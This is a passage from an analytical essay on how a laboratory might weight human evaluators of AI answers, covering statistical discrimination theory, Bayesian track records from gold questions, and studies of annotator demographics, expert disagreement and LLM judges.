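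Aigner and Cain doubted that this penalty could explain the pay gaps of their time, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30% for people with equal schooling. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers. Employers who mind risk less will bid for the people others undervalue, and a large penalty would give someone a reason to write a better test. A laboratory with thousands of evaluators can spread its risk easily, so it has little reason to penalize individuals for uncertainty. It can also improve its own test by rewording its gold questions.

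### What Aigner and Cain count as discrimination

Aigner and Cain define economic discrimination as unequal pay for equally productive workers. Between groups, this means average pay that is out of proportion to average productivity. They conclude that Phelps's model contains no economic discrimination between groups, because the employer pays each worker their expected productivity and makes no systematic error about either group.

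When group averages differ, evaluators with the same test score can differ in average accuracy. Among evaluators who score 90% on the ten-question test, those with a health qualification are right 85% of the time on average, and those without are right 80% of the time. Equal pay for equal scores would therefore underpay evaluators with the qualification relative to what they produce.

Individuals still get less than they deserve, but Aigner and Cain regard this as unavoidable whenever information is imperfect. For example, if firms pay all college graduates the same wage, the best graduates are underpaid. Aigner and Cain also question the common complaint that employers judge people by their group instead of their "own" characteristics, because a test score also places a person in the group of everyone with that score.

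Their definition is less reassuring for the father with no health qualification who is right about doses 97% of the time. After ten gold questions, his estimate will be 83.5% on average, while an equally good pharmacist's will be 88.5%. The group averages lower both estimates, but they lower his more. Aigner and Cain show that equally skilled people face such a gap at every level of skill when group averages differ, and they call this "profoundly disturbing". They trace the differences in average skill largely to earlier discrimination, for instance in schooling, and say that pay according to expected productivity isn't necessarily good social policy. Their definition therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong to treat him this way.

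### How quickly a track record takes over

The gap between him and the pharmacist shrinks as they answer more gold questions. The Beta distribution makes it easy to see how fast. Unlike the normal curve, it never allows a reliability above 100%, and its two parameters work like imaginary answers from before the test. For group A, the people with a health qualification, the laboratory starts from Beta(8,2), or eight right answers and two wrong ones, which average 80%. For group B, the people without one, it starts from Beta(7,3), which averages 70%. It then adds each person's real answers. After $k$ right answers to $n$ gold questions, the estimates are

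$$\hat p_A=\frac{8+k}{10+n},\qquad \hat p_B=\frac{7+k}{10+n}$$

This is Phelps's weighted average again, with $\gamma=n/(n+10)$. The following table shows two people with identical records, one from each group.

| Gold questions right | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Weight, group A | Weight, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None asked yet | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.73 | 1.39 |
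| 45 of 50 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 2.01 |

After nine right answers out of ten, the person from group B has only the weight that someone from group A starts with. If both get 90 out of 100 right, their weights are nearly equal.

Even a tiny difference in weight can decide a vote, though. Suppose the two people with 90 right answers out of 100 disagree about a dose, and nobody else has judged it. The person from group A is right with probability 52%, so their answer wins the weighted vote. Over 1,000 such disagreements, group A's answer would win every time, although the person from group B would be right in about 480. When other people also vote, the difference matters only if their votes are almost evenly split.

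The number of imaginary answers, ten here, also sets how much people within a group are assumed to differ. Beta(8,2) has a standard deviation of 12 points. Beta(80,20) has the same average but a standard deviation of only 4, so it suits a group whose members are much alike. If the laboratory started from Beta(80,20) and Beta(70,30), nine right answers out of ten would raise the estimates only to 81% and 72%. A laboratory can therefore get both group averages right and still give far too little weight to good records, because it underestimates how much people within each group differ.

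### How much a group gap can tell

The ten-point gap in this example is large. Take two groups of equal size whose average reliabilities differ by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each. Each group's average lies 2.5 points from the overall average, so the share of the variance in reliability that membership explains is

$$\frac{2.5^2}{2.5^2+15^2}=\frac{6.25}{231.25}\approx 3\%$$

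If reliability is roughly normally distributed, a random person from the lower group will be more reliable than a random person from the higher group about 41% of the time.

A gold question does much better. Write $X=1$ if a person answers it correctly and $X=0$ if not. The covariance between $X$ and the person's reliability $p$ equals the variance of $p$, so the squared correlation, which is the share of variance explained, simplifies to

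$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}=\frac{0.0231}{0.8\times 0.2}\approx 14\%$$

where $\bar p$ is the average reliability, here 0.8. A single gold question is thus about five times as informative as group membership. After ten gold questions, the track record explains about 63% of the variance, and adding membership raises this by less than half a percentage point.

Group membership can be worth more when the gap between groups is wide. The gap would have to be nearly 14 points for membership to be worth one gold question. If people with a pharmacy licence beat everyone else by 25 points on doses, and half the evaluators had one, the licence would explain about 41% of the variance and be worth roughly two gold questions. That would help in deciding whom to invite to a test, but it's a poor reason to skip the test. The actual gaps have to be measured.

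Haberman and Sinharay (2011), in *How Does the Knowledge of Subgroup Membership of Examinees Affect the Prediction*, used data from four testing programmes to predict examinees' true scores on one part of an exam. Knowing an examinee's subgroup didn't improve the prediction. These examinees had presumably answered more questions than a new evaluator has, so the result fits the arithmetic for long track records better than for short ones.

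### When the belief about the group is wrong

So far the laboratory has known the true group averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that decision-makers who are wrong about these averages can behave exactly like those who are right, and like those who simply dislike the group.

Imagine three laboratories that give applicants ten gold questions:

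- The well-informed laboratory believes that group A averages 80% and group B 70%, which is true of its applicants. It admits anyone with an estimate of at least 85%.
- The misinformed laboratory has the same beliefs and the same rule, but its group B applicants really average 80%.
- The prejudiced laboratory knows that both of its groups average 80%. It dislikes group B, so it demands an estimate of 90% from them and 85% from everyone else.

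With the Beta formulas, all three laboratories require nine correct answers from members of group A and ten from members of group B, so nobody could tell the laboratories apart by whom they admit.

Researchers often try to find the cause by comparing decisions with the groups' true results. If group B really averages 80%, the well-informed laboratory's explanation fails. But a researcher who assumes that employers know the averages will then conclude that the cause is prejudice, which is wrong about the misinformed laboratory. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether dislike or beliefs were responsible, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

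They propose three ways to find out why decision-makers hold groups to different standards. The most direct is to ask decision-makers what they believe and compare the answers with the true averages. Researchers can also supply more evidence of the same kind about each person. If the three laboratories ask 100 gold questions instead of ten, they all require 86 correct answers from group A. The well-informed and misinformed laboratories now require 87 from group B, but the prejudiced one requires 91. More evidence shrinks a difference caused by beliefs but not one caused by dislike. It doesn't show whether the beliefs are right. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as a licence alongside a test score, wouldn't work because the laboratory might think licences are more informative for one group than for the other.

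The third method is to give people the correct averages and see whether they behave differently. This should change the behaviour of people who were merely misinformed, but probably not of people who use the belief to hide their dislike.

Bohren and colleagues tried this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work marketplace. They had 589 workers from the United States and India answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 workers' profiles, which gave age, gender and nationality along with details such as a favourite film. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. They knew that a hired worker would earn them one cent per right answer, so a wage offer in cents can be compared directly with the number of questions a worker got right.

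| Comparison | Gap in wage offers | Gap the employers believed in | True gap in scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indians ahead of Americans | 2.14 | 2.72 | −0.65 |
| Men ahead of women | 1.05 | 1.89 | 3.32 |

The employers offered Indians more than Americans, and their belief that Indians had scored much higher was more than enough to explain this. Americans had actually scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. The gender gap in offers was smaller than the gap in scores, mostly because employers underestimated the gap in scores. The usual comparison of offers with true scores would instead suggest prejudice against Americans in the first case and against men in the second. Gender explained only about 3.5% of the variance in workers' scores, and nationality about 0.1%.

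The researchers then told the employers the true averages and showed them ten more profiles. The premium for Indians halved, to 1.07 cents. The gap between men and women widened from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, because employers learnt that the true averages differed by more than they had thought. Correct information can therefore increase unequal treatment as well as reduce it. The researchers didn't ask employers about their beliefs again, so some of the change could have other causes, such as employers wanting to please the researchers.

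A laboratory that calculates group averages from its own gold questions is less likely to rely on hearsay than these employers were, but it can still make mistakes if it borrows an average from elsewhere. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who knows the averages for two whole populations but doesn't realise that the stronger members of one group are more likely to apply. Similarly, adults without a health qualification might average 70% on dose questions, while those who sign up to judge doses for pay average 80%. Wrong beliefs can also persist when there is no feedback to correct them, or even become true if people who expect their judgments to be given little weight stop trying.

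For the joke about pilgrims, the only average the laboratory can check is how often religious evaluators agree with its own staff. It may predict that figure perfectly, but it will still pull its estimate for each evaluator towards their group's average. If religious evaluators as a group agree with the staff less often, one who has agreed every time will get a lower weight than a non-religious colleague with the same record.

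## How well traits predict accuracy when the answer is known

By the earlier arithmetic, the laboratory learns very little about any one person from a five-point gap between two groups, but about as much from a 25-point gap as from two gold questions. Researchers who checked evaluators against known answers have found no measurable gap for some traits and a gap of more than 40 points for one.

### Region, sex, age and schooling

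Much of the early evidence comes from Mechanical Turk and is now mostly of historical interest. In 2012 Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, in *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels*, studied 263 workers who judged whether book pages were relevant to a search topic. They scored the workers' judgements against those that participants in a book-search competition had already made.

The task had two versions. The strict version paid 50 cents for ten pages, included trap questions, and was open only to workers who had completed over 100 tasks with an approval rate of at least 95%. The simple version paid 25 cents, had fewer checks, and was open to anyone.

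Region had the strongest relation to accuracy. In both versions, workers in Asia were less accurate than workers in America or Europe. Kazai and colleagues suspect that many of the Asian workers didn't know enough English for the task, and note that the Asian workers who did well spent significantly longer on it. If they are right, region was a rough proxy for language skill, which a short English test would measure directly.

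Neither version restricted where workers lived, but workers from different regions chose different versions. Americans made up 64% of the workers in the strict version, while Asians made up 61% in the simple one. A comparison of the two versions therefore compares different people as well as different rules. This can't explain the regional gap within each version, but it does mean that averages a laboratory borrows from another project may not apply to its own workers.

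Education had no significant relation to accuracy, which surprised the researchers. Workers who read books often were more accurate, and so were older, more conscientious and more open-minded workers. These correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.24, so each trait accounted for only about 3 to 6% of the variation in how workers ranked. In the earlier example, one gold question accounted for 14%. No personality trait was significantly related to accuracy in the simple version.

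Women were more accurate than men in the strict version and less accurate in the simple one. Both differences were statistically significant, but they disappeared when the researchers pooled the data. The mix of regions may explain part of this, since most of the American workers who gave their gender were women and most of the Indian workers were men, but that mix should have made women look better in both versions. A laboratory that gave women more weight based on the strict version would have got worse results on the simple one.

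Kazai and colleagues tested one trait at a time, so their results don't show how much of any difference would remain among people from the same region. They still concluded by describing desirable workers as "open and conscientious middle-aged females in the US" who read books regularly, but correlations this weak are a poor reason to hire by that description.

In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) recruited a preset mix of 210 Mechanical Turk workers, with 15 men and 15 women from each of seven ethnic groups. Each worker drew boxes around 50 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in ten street photographs, a routine task in training self-driving cars. The main score was the area where a worker's box overlapped the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered.

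The workers' sex made no significant difference, but their ethnicity did, explaining about 8% of the variation between workers on the main score and 11% on a second one. Some of that is due to chance, because sorting 210 people into seven groups at random would explain about 3%.

Haliburton and colleagues don't know what caused the difference. The task needs little English, but differences in screens or working conditions could produce the same pattern. People had also drawn the reference boxes, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a randomly chosen worker from each group as the reference, and their conclusions held. This confirms that the groups drew different boxes, but not which group was right.

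They acknowledge that hiring only from the most accurate group would have given better boxes in this experiment. But they warn against generalising, since another group might do best on another task, and they recommend recruiting from all groups so that the best one is always included. More simply, an employer who has seen a worker draw 50 boxes can score the boxes and ignore the worker's ethnicity.

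### Letting an algorithm choose the group

Some researchers have automated the search for useful traits. The method in *The wisdom of minority* (2014) has three stages, which Awwad (2018), in *Context-Aware Worker Selection For Efficient Quality Control In Crowdsourcing*, calls probing, discovery and targeting:

1. The system sends a small part of the job to everyone and collects facts about them, from their profiles or a questionnaire.
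2. It estimates how accurate each worker was and looks for attributes that go with accuracy.
3. It sends the rest of the job to workers who have those attributes.

*The wisdom of minority* reports significantly better accuracy for the same or sometimes a smaller budget. The saving comes from targeting people who are likely to be accurate, without needing any answers from them first.

Microsoft applied for a patent on such a system in 2014 and received it in 2020. In that patent, Zhao, Fuxman and Li (2020), in *Worker group identification*, list the characteristics it could use, including education, college major, languages, hobbies, ethnic background, gender and age. One version predicts the accuracy $\tau_i$ of worker $i$ by regression:

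$$\tau_i=\beta_0+\beta_1X_i^{(1)}+\dots+\beta_tX_i^{(t)}+\varepsilon$$

Each $X$ records one worker attribute, each $\beta$ is the number of points that attribute adds or subtracts, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The system ranks workers by predicted accuracy and keeps those at the top. Another version finds the attribute most closely tied to accuracy, say college major, and then picks the best majors. If too few workers share a major, it merges that major with another, such as business with engineering.

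In the patent, the system can also send the chosen group any further task, "regardless of the subject matter". That would apply a prediction about one kind of question to every other kind. A patent describes what a company might do, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft ever selected workers by ethnicity or gender.

A search through many traits can easily find one that looks useful by luck. Suppose the laboratory gives 100 people five gold questions each and compares them on 20 yes-or-no traits. Half the people have each trait, and none of the traits is related to accuracy. If the people average 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the most promising trait will typically show a gap of about nine points in accuracy between people with and without it. At least one trait also has a 64% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance. The laboratory can reduce the risk of being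 misled by checking the winning trait on new people before using it.

Awwad used 926 multiple-choice tasks and 400 workers to compare the method with picking workers at random. On easy tasks, randomly picked workers soon did as well as selected ones. On hard tasks, random groups stayed inaccurate and selection helped, especially when the system had learnt from more than five or ten probe questions.

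However, Awwad had no answer key for these tasks and treated the answer that most workers gave as correct. The method therefore selected workers whose profiles were typical of people who agree with the majority. Majorities are most likely to be wrong on hard questions, which is where the method seemed to help most.

In a second dataset of Awwad's, which had known correct answers, 140 people answered 60 questions about sport, botany and technology and were right 61.3% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 80% of the questions, and a vote that used estimated reliabilities was right on 81.3%. When so many people answer each question, even a good prediction of who is reliable can improve accuracy only a little.

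### Practice with the material

The largest accuracy gap comes from a small study with an exact answer key. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), freelancers read articles and judged whether a person or an AI model had written each one. In the first round, each freelancer read 30 human-written and 30 AI-written articles.

Four of the first five readers rarely or never used AI models for writing, and they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well. The result is persuasive despite the small numbers because the trait correctly predicted how new people would perform.

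| | Rarely or never write with AI (4 people) | Often write with AI (5 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI articles correctly identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | about 52% | about 3% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

Overall accuracy was about 52% for non-users and 95% for frequent users. The log-odds formula gives a frequent user's vote a weight of about 2.9 and a non-user's less than 0.1. Non-users were nearly as confident as frequent users, so weighting votes by confidence would have missed most of the difference in accuracy.

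The five frequent users then read 240 more articles, including some that the researchers had disguised to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. But one of the five, who had been right 90% of the time in the first round, fell to 58% when the articles came from o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and to 48% when those articles were also disguised. This reader had come to rely too heavily on informal language as a sign of a human author. The group kept its advantage when the model changed, and only fresh gold questions could have revealed this reader's decline.

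### Experts against crowds, and tests against credentials

Experts often do better than crowd workers, but their expertise usually comes with other advantages. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All three were doctoral students in politics or government and served as the experts, while 165 crowd workers and 13 AI models followed the same written rules. The crowd workers agreed with the three students much less than most of the models did.

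Nakamura and colleagues had no answer key, so this result is about agreement, not accuracy. They expected the crowd workers to do worse because they had less incentive to pay attention. If that explains the result, the students' training in politics may have mattered less than their interest in their own study. The researchers also found that clarifying a vague set of rules raised agreement among the students and between the students and the models.

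DataAnnotation, the supplier that screens evaluators with tests, argues that credentials can be a poor guide to performance. A small experiment in *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) lets us compare the two. Ten researchers and master's students at the University of Malta and ten Mechanical Turk workers took two one-minute tests. They turned a mouse wheel to follow changes in the brightness of a green screen in one test and in the pitch of a sound in the other. They then used the wheel to record how engaged a player seemed in 30 videos of shooting games.

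Barthet and colleagues measured how closely a person's curve rose and fell with a reference curve, on a scale from −1 to 1, and called anyone below zero unreliable. The short tests correctly predicted who would be reliable on the game videos in 16 of 20 cases, which the researchers present as a success.

All ten crowd workers were unreliable on the videos, and nine of the ten university people were reliable. Someone who skipped the tests and trusted only the university group would have been right about 19 of the 20 people. The tests added no useful information beyond group membership, and within the university group they were wrong about four of the ten people.

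However, this result doesn't show that a degree predicts accuracy better than a test does. The university group worked in one room with the same screens and headphones, and researchers were there to answer questions. The crowd workers used their own equipment wherever they liked. They were the ten applicants out of 25 with the best test scores, but a weak applicant pool or poor working conditions could explain why they all did badly.

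How engaged a player looked had no right answer either. Barthet and colleagues compared each person with the median of four others from the same group who had watched the same videos, so a group whose members disagree will look unreliable, whatever the reason. The tests also measured whether people could see, hear and respond promptly, which is only part of judging engagement. Ten gold questions on doses would be much closer to the work they are meant to predict.

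### How often experts disagree with each other

Two people with the same credential often disagree when they judge AI answers, even on questions with a right answer, so not all holders of a credential can be highly reliable. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors. Each judgement recorded whether an AI answer met a stated criterion in HealthBench, a large collection of tests for medical AI. Two doctors usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

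The doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven doctors with unusual grading habits, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 2.4% mostly reflects how lenient each doctor is, so it doesn't show that weighting doctors individually would achieve very little. A careful doctor and a careless one can approve the same share of answers while being right at very different rates. The analysis rules out large gains from correcting for leniency, but without an answer key it can't show whether some of these doctors are much more reliable than others.

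Borgohain and Mariathas found that judging cases within their own specialty had no effect on doctors' accuracy. But they had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged, and they acknowledge that this test was too weak to rule out a real effect.

The questions themselves explained disagreement better than the doctors' traits did. When a prompt was ambiguous or left out information that the doctors needed, the odds of disagreement were more than two and a half times as high. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Supplying a missing age or weight may therefore reduce disagreement more than hiring a more senior doctor, although ambiguous or incomplete prompts also explained only about 3% of the total variance.

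Agreement was far worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight qualities. Their intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, even though they had similar training and the same instructions. The psychiatrists differed systematically because they held different views of good care, so some of their disagreements aren't errors.

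Grading by lawyers shows how much the design of the task can matter. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades reached 0.58 on the same kind of scale, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The standard formula for averaging ratings predicts about 0.81 for the average of three professors' grades.

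German graders also disagreed widely when they had a model solution but no points scheme. Fifteen or sixteen of them graded each of 15 practice exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points. Nagl also cites evidence that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

Detailed marking criteria help evaluators agree a good deal more. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked AI reasoning issue by issue and reached an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually ask for at least 0.67. Two lawyers are a small sample, and this score isn't directly comparable with the professors' figures. Still, Nagl's review also found that human raters in general agree more when they have criteria written for the specific task, particularly with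 worked examples or training.

Lawyers can show strong or weak agreement, depending on what a laboratory asks them to do. If a laboratory gives lawyers vague questions and students precise ones, it may conclude that lawyers are unreliable when the difference comes from its instructions.

### When a model does as well as the expert

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) tested people and an AI model on labelling evaluative language, such as praise and criticism. The model was consistently more accurate than trainee linguists and about as accurate as a senior researcher. This implies that the senior researcher was also more accurate than the trainees, so seniority still predicted accuracy among the humans.

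A licence can likewise remain a good predictor of accuracy after a model has become more accurate than the people who hold it. Suppose a model gets 95% of dose questions right, pharmacists 90% and people without a qualification 70%, and all of them err independently. The licence still distinguishes more accurate people from less accurate ones as well as it did before the model existed. But one pharmacist can't overrule the model, because the pharmacist's log-odds weight is 2.20 and the model's is 2.94. Two pharmacists who agree can overrule it, because their weights add.

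A single pharmacist's objection is still a useful warning. It lowers the probability that the model is right from 95% to 68%, whereas an objection from someone without a qualification lowers it only to 89%. A laboratory with little time for rechecking should therefore start with the answers that pharmacists dispute. This works less well if pharmacists and the model tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both learnt from the same faulty reference book.

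It is harder to tell whether models have caught up than the headline results of these studies suggest, because most of the studies measure agreement rather than accuracy. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could agree with medical experts on whether answers were correct at least as well as the experts agreed with each other.

A model that agrees with experts more than they agree with one another may be more accurate than they are. If each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time and they err independently, two experts will agree about 75% of the time, but a model that is always right will agree with each of them 85% of the time. Or a model with high agreement may just be good at giving the most common expert answer. *CQA-Eval* compared the model with averaged expert ratings, which are steadier than any one expert's, and this would also raise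 the model's score.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners for the Thai bar and 26 models graded the same 15 answers. All 29 graders gave similar scores on the ten answers for which the official rules settled the marking. On the other five, the rules allowed two readings, and the models mostly followed the one that most examiners preferred. A laboratory that picks the model that agrees best with its experts will therefore get one that rarely sides with the minority expert.

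The most specialised experts may still notice things that models miss. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a model's judgements of AI-written research reports with those of "near-experts" and of "deep experts", whose knowledge matched the topic more closely. The model's judgements correlated more strongly with the near-experts', although on whether the answer was relevant, the model agreed more with the deep experts (54.7%, against 43.3% for the near-experts). The deep experts had more specific expectations about how thoroughly a report should support its claims.

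Nakamura and colleagues conclude that label quality gives little reason to prefer attentive humans to recent models for classifying texts. For work like theirs, a general credential such as being a doctoral student probably no longer justifies much extra weight. The case is stronger for a credential that shows close knowledge of the exact subject, but even there the evidence is thin. Models have also improved since several of these studies, so experts probably have an advantage in fewer subjects now.

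### When a trait improved the result

Facebook asked its users to correct details of shops and other places, such as phone numbers and opening hours. Most contributors did so only once or twice and never built up a track record, so Facebook had a good reason to use traits. Eisenschlos's undated paper, *Predicting the quality of new contributors to the Facebook crowdsourcing system*, explains that contributions from newcomers previously had no effect until the newcomers had proved themselves. Facebook was therefore ignoring a large share of the information it received.

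Only 57% of newcomers' contributions were correct. Eisenschlos built a model that estimated the chance that each one was right from three kinds of evidence:

- facts about the contributor, such as demographics and how they used Facebook
- facts about the place, such as its type and popularity
- facts about the contribution, such as the contributor's connection to the place and whether they had suggested a new detail or voted on someone else's

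The aim was to find contributions that were right more than 90% of the time while keeping a reasonable share of the correct ones. All three kinds of evidence helped, but facts about the contribution helped most. The log-odds formula gives a contribution with a 90% chance of being right nearly eight times the weight of one with a 57% chance. Eisenschlos's stated purpose was to "give a voice to new contributors". Their previous weight was zero, so the model could only increase it.

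Traits were useful here because Facebook couldn't test people who would contribute only once. The imagined laboratory can test its evaluators, so it needs traits only until the evaluators have answered the gold questions. Awwad's results suggest that even before then, traits help mainly on hard questions, where evaluators picked at random do badly.

The traits that helped most described contact with the thing being judged. Writing with AI helped people recognise AI text, and a connection to a place helped people describe it. Region and gender were less directly related to the task, and what they predicted depended on who had signed up and under what rules. A laboratory hiring people to answer dose questions would therefore do better to ask applicants how often they measure out medicine than where they come from or how long they spent at school. That question would favour the father who measures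 out his daughter's epilepsy medicine, and the laboratory could then check his accuracy with ten gold questions.

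## When disagreement is not error

The laboratory can use gold questions to measure how well the father judges doses. But the joke about pilgrims has no right answer, so any evaluator's score on it depends on whose answer the laboratory uses as the standard.

### Scores without a right answer

The laboratory could score an evaluator by how often she agrees with its staff, with most other evaluators, or with other members of her group. It could also repeat a question after a month and check whether she gives the same answer. Suppose a Catholic evaluator finds every joke about pilgrims demeaning. She always gives the same answer when asked again, and she agrees fairly often with other religious evaluators but rarely with a mostly secular majority. Her score could be very high or very low depending on the measure, although she judges with equal care throughout.

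The choice makes a large difference in real data. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published safety judgements of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of races and age groups, and each person judged every conversation. A safety expert at Google also judged them, and five other experts checked the verdicts. The experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% it was the other way round.

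An evaluator who always voted with the majority would therefore score 100% when graded against the crowd's verdicts and 66% when graded against the experts'. The experts also write the guidelines for evaluators, so their verdicts are probably the best evidence of what Google's policy means, but it's much less clear that this holds for what users would find harmful.

### Groups differ, but beliefs differ more

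If careful people disagree because of their experience, groups with different experiences should judge differently on average. They do, though not always where researchers expected.

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were everyday remarks in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and five merely contained swearwords. The workers also filled in questionnaires measuring racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, and attitudes towards free speech, the harm done by hate speech, and tradition.

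Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Participants with more racist beliefs found the posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so these beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation between participants, while race accounted for only about 1% in a sample that was 13% Black. Some of the link with beliefs is close to circular, because a person who thinks racism is rare will see less of it in a post. But political leaning, which is less directly tied to the question, still accounted for about 14%.

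Sap and colleagues expected white participants to rate the posts in African American English more harshly than Black participants did, but found no significant difference. In their second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberals did, although some of these posts also contained vulgar words. A laboratory that balanced its evaluators by race but ignored their politics would miss much of this disagreement.

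Sap and colleagues also tested whose judgements were closer to those of Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a text is. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with ratings from people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers describe this part as a pilot study.

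Group differences can also change which system looks better. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) had more than 1,000 crowd workers judge whether speakers in 500 video clips sounded positive or negative. They then measured the accuracy of existing AI models against the labels from different demographic groups. A model's accuracy varied by up to 4.9 percentage points depending on the group, more than the improvement most papers reported at the time.

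### Predicting one person's judgement

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average of their group. Suppose 60% of religious evaluators find the pilgrim joke demeaning and 40% of the others do. A survey would easily detect this difference, but a laboratory that guessed each person's verdict from their religion would still be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

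In 2023 two groups of researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether demographics help with such guesses. Both used the same collection of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, which 17,280 Americans had rated for toxicity.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a language model to predict an evaluator's rating of a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, from the comment and facts about the evaluator. The facts included race, gender, education, politics, religion and answers to a short survey about life online.

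| What the model received | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and an ID number for the evaluator | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group traits improve a model that already learns each person's habits from their own ratings. Using 5,002 of the same evaluators, they added a component shared by all evaluators of the same gender, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation, one trait at a time. As a control, they randomly assigned people to groups of the same sizes. The real groups gave no significant improvement over random groups or no groups. For women's ratings, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups,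 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups.

The two studies conflict mostly because their models started with different information. Fleisig and colleagues tested whether demographics help when the model has no other information about a person, and Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether they still help when it has that person's own ratings. In the gold-question calculation, group membership likewise added almost nothing after ten answers. The studies also tested different traits, since Orlikowski and colleagues left out politics and race, which was the most useful single demographic trait in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment.

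This doesn't explain why ID numbers made the predictions of Fleisig and colleagues slightly worse. An ID should help, because it links all of one person's ratings. They suspect that their language model makes poor use of a bare number. An earlier system by Mitchell Gordon and others, which had a different design, supports this. With IDs and demographics, it had an error of 0.61 on the same data, compared with 0.80 for Fleisig and colleagues' system.

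A larger experiment two years later explained more. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five collections with 2,614 evaluators in all, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. (The safety judgements were the DICES ones.) This time the model received each person's age, gender, race and education together, as a line of text. The researchers tested it in two ways:

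- On new texts from evaluators it had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions a little and an ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID gave no further gain.
- On evaluators it had never seen, demographics gave a negligible gain.

The model's gains did not carry over to new evaluators, as they should have if it had learnt how groups such as middle-aged women with degrees tend to judge. The researchers compared evaluators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one, and found that the large gains all came from people with unique combinations. For these people, a description such as "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree" identified a single person, so the model could match it to her past votes.

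The 2023 gains may have come partly from the same effect. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, more than 91% of the full profiles matched only one evaluator. They also divided the data by comment, so most evaluators presumably appeared in both training and testing. But identifying individual evaluators can't explain all of the gains. A model that received only an evaluator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also reached an error of 0.79, and each combination of those answers matched 31 evaluators on average.

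I would not read much into small differences between these errors. When Fleisig and colleagues supplied gender alone, the error rose to 1.0, although a well-trained model could have ignored it. A better test would give a model people's opinions as well as their demographics, then test it on evaluators who weren't in its training data. The 2025 experiment tested new evaluators but had no data on opinions. Beliefs strongly predicted ratings in the work of Sap and colleagues, so opinions would probably help more than age or education did.

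Even if the laboratory could predict with certainty that a religious evaluator would call the pilgrim joke demeaning, the prediction would not be evidence about the main question, which is whether her judgement should count for less.

### Disagreement inside a group

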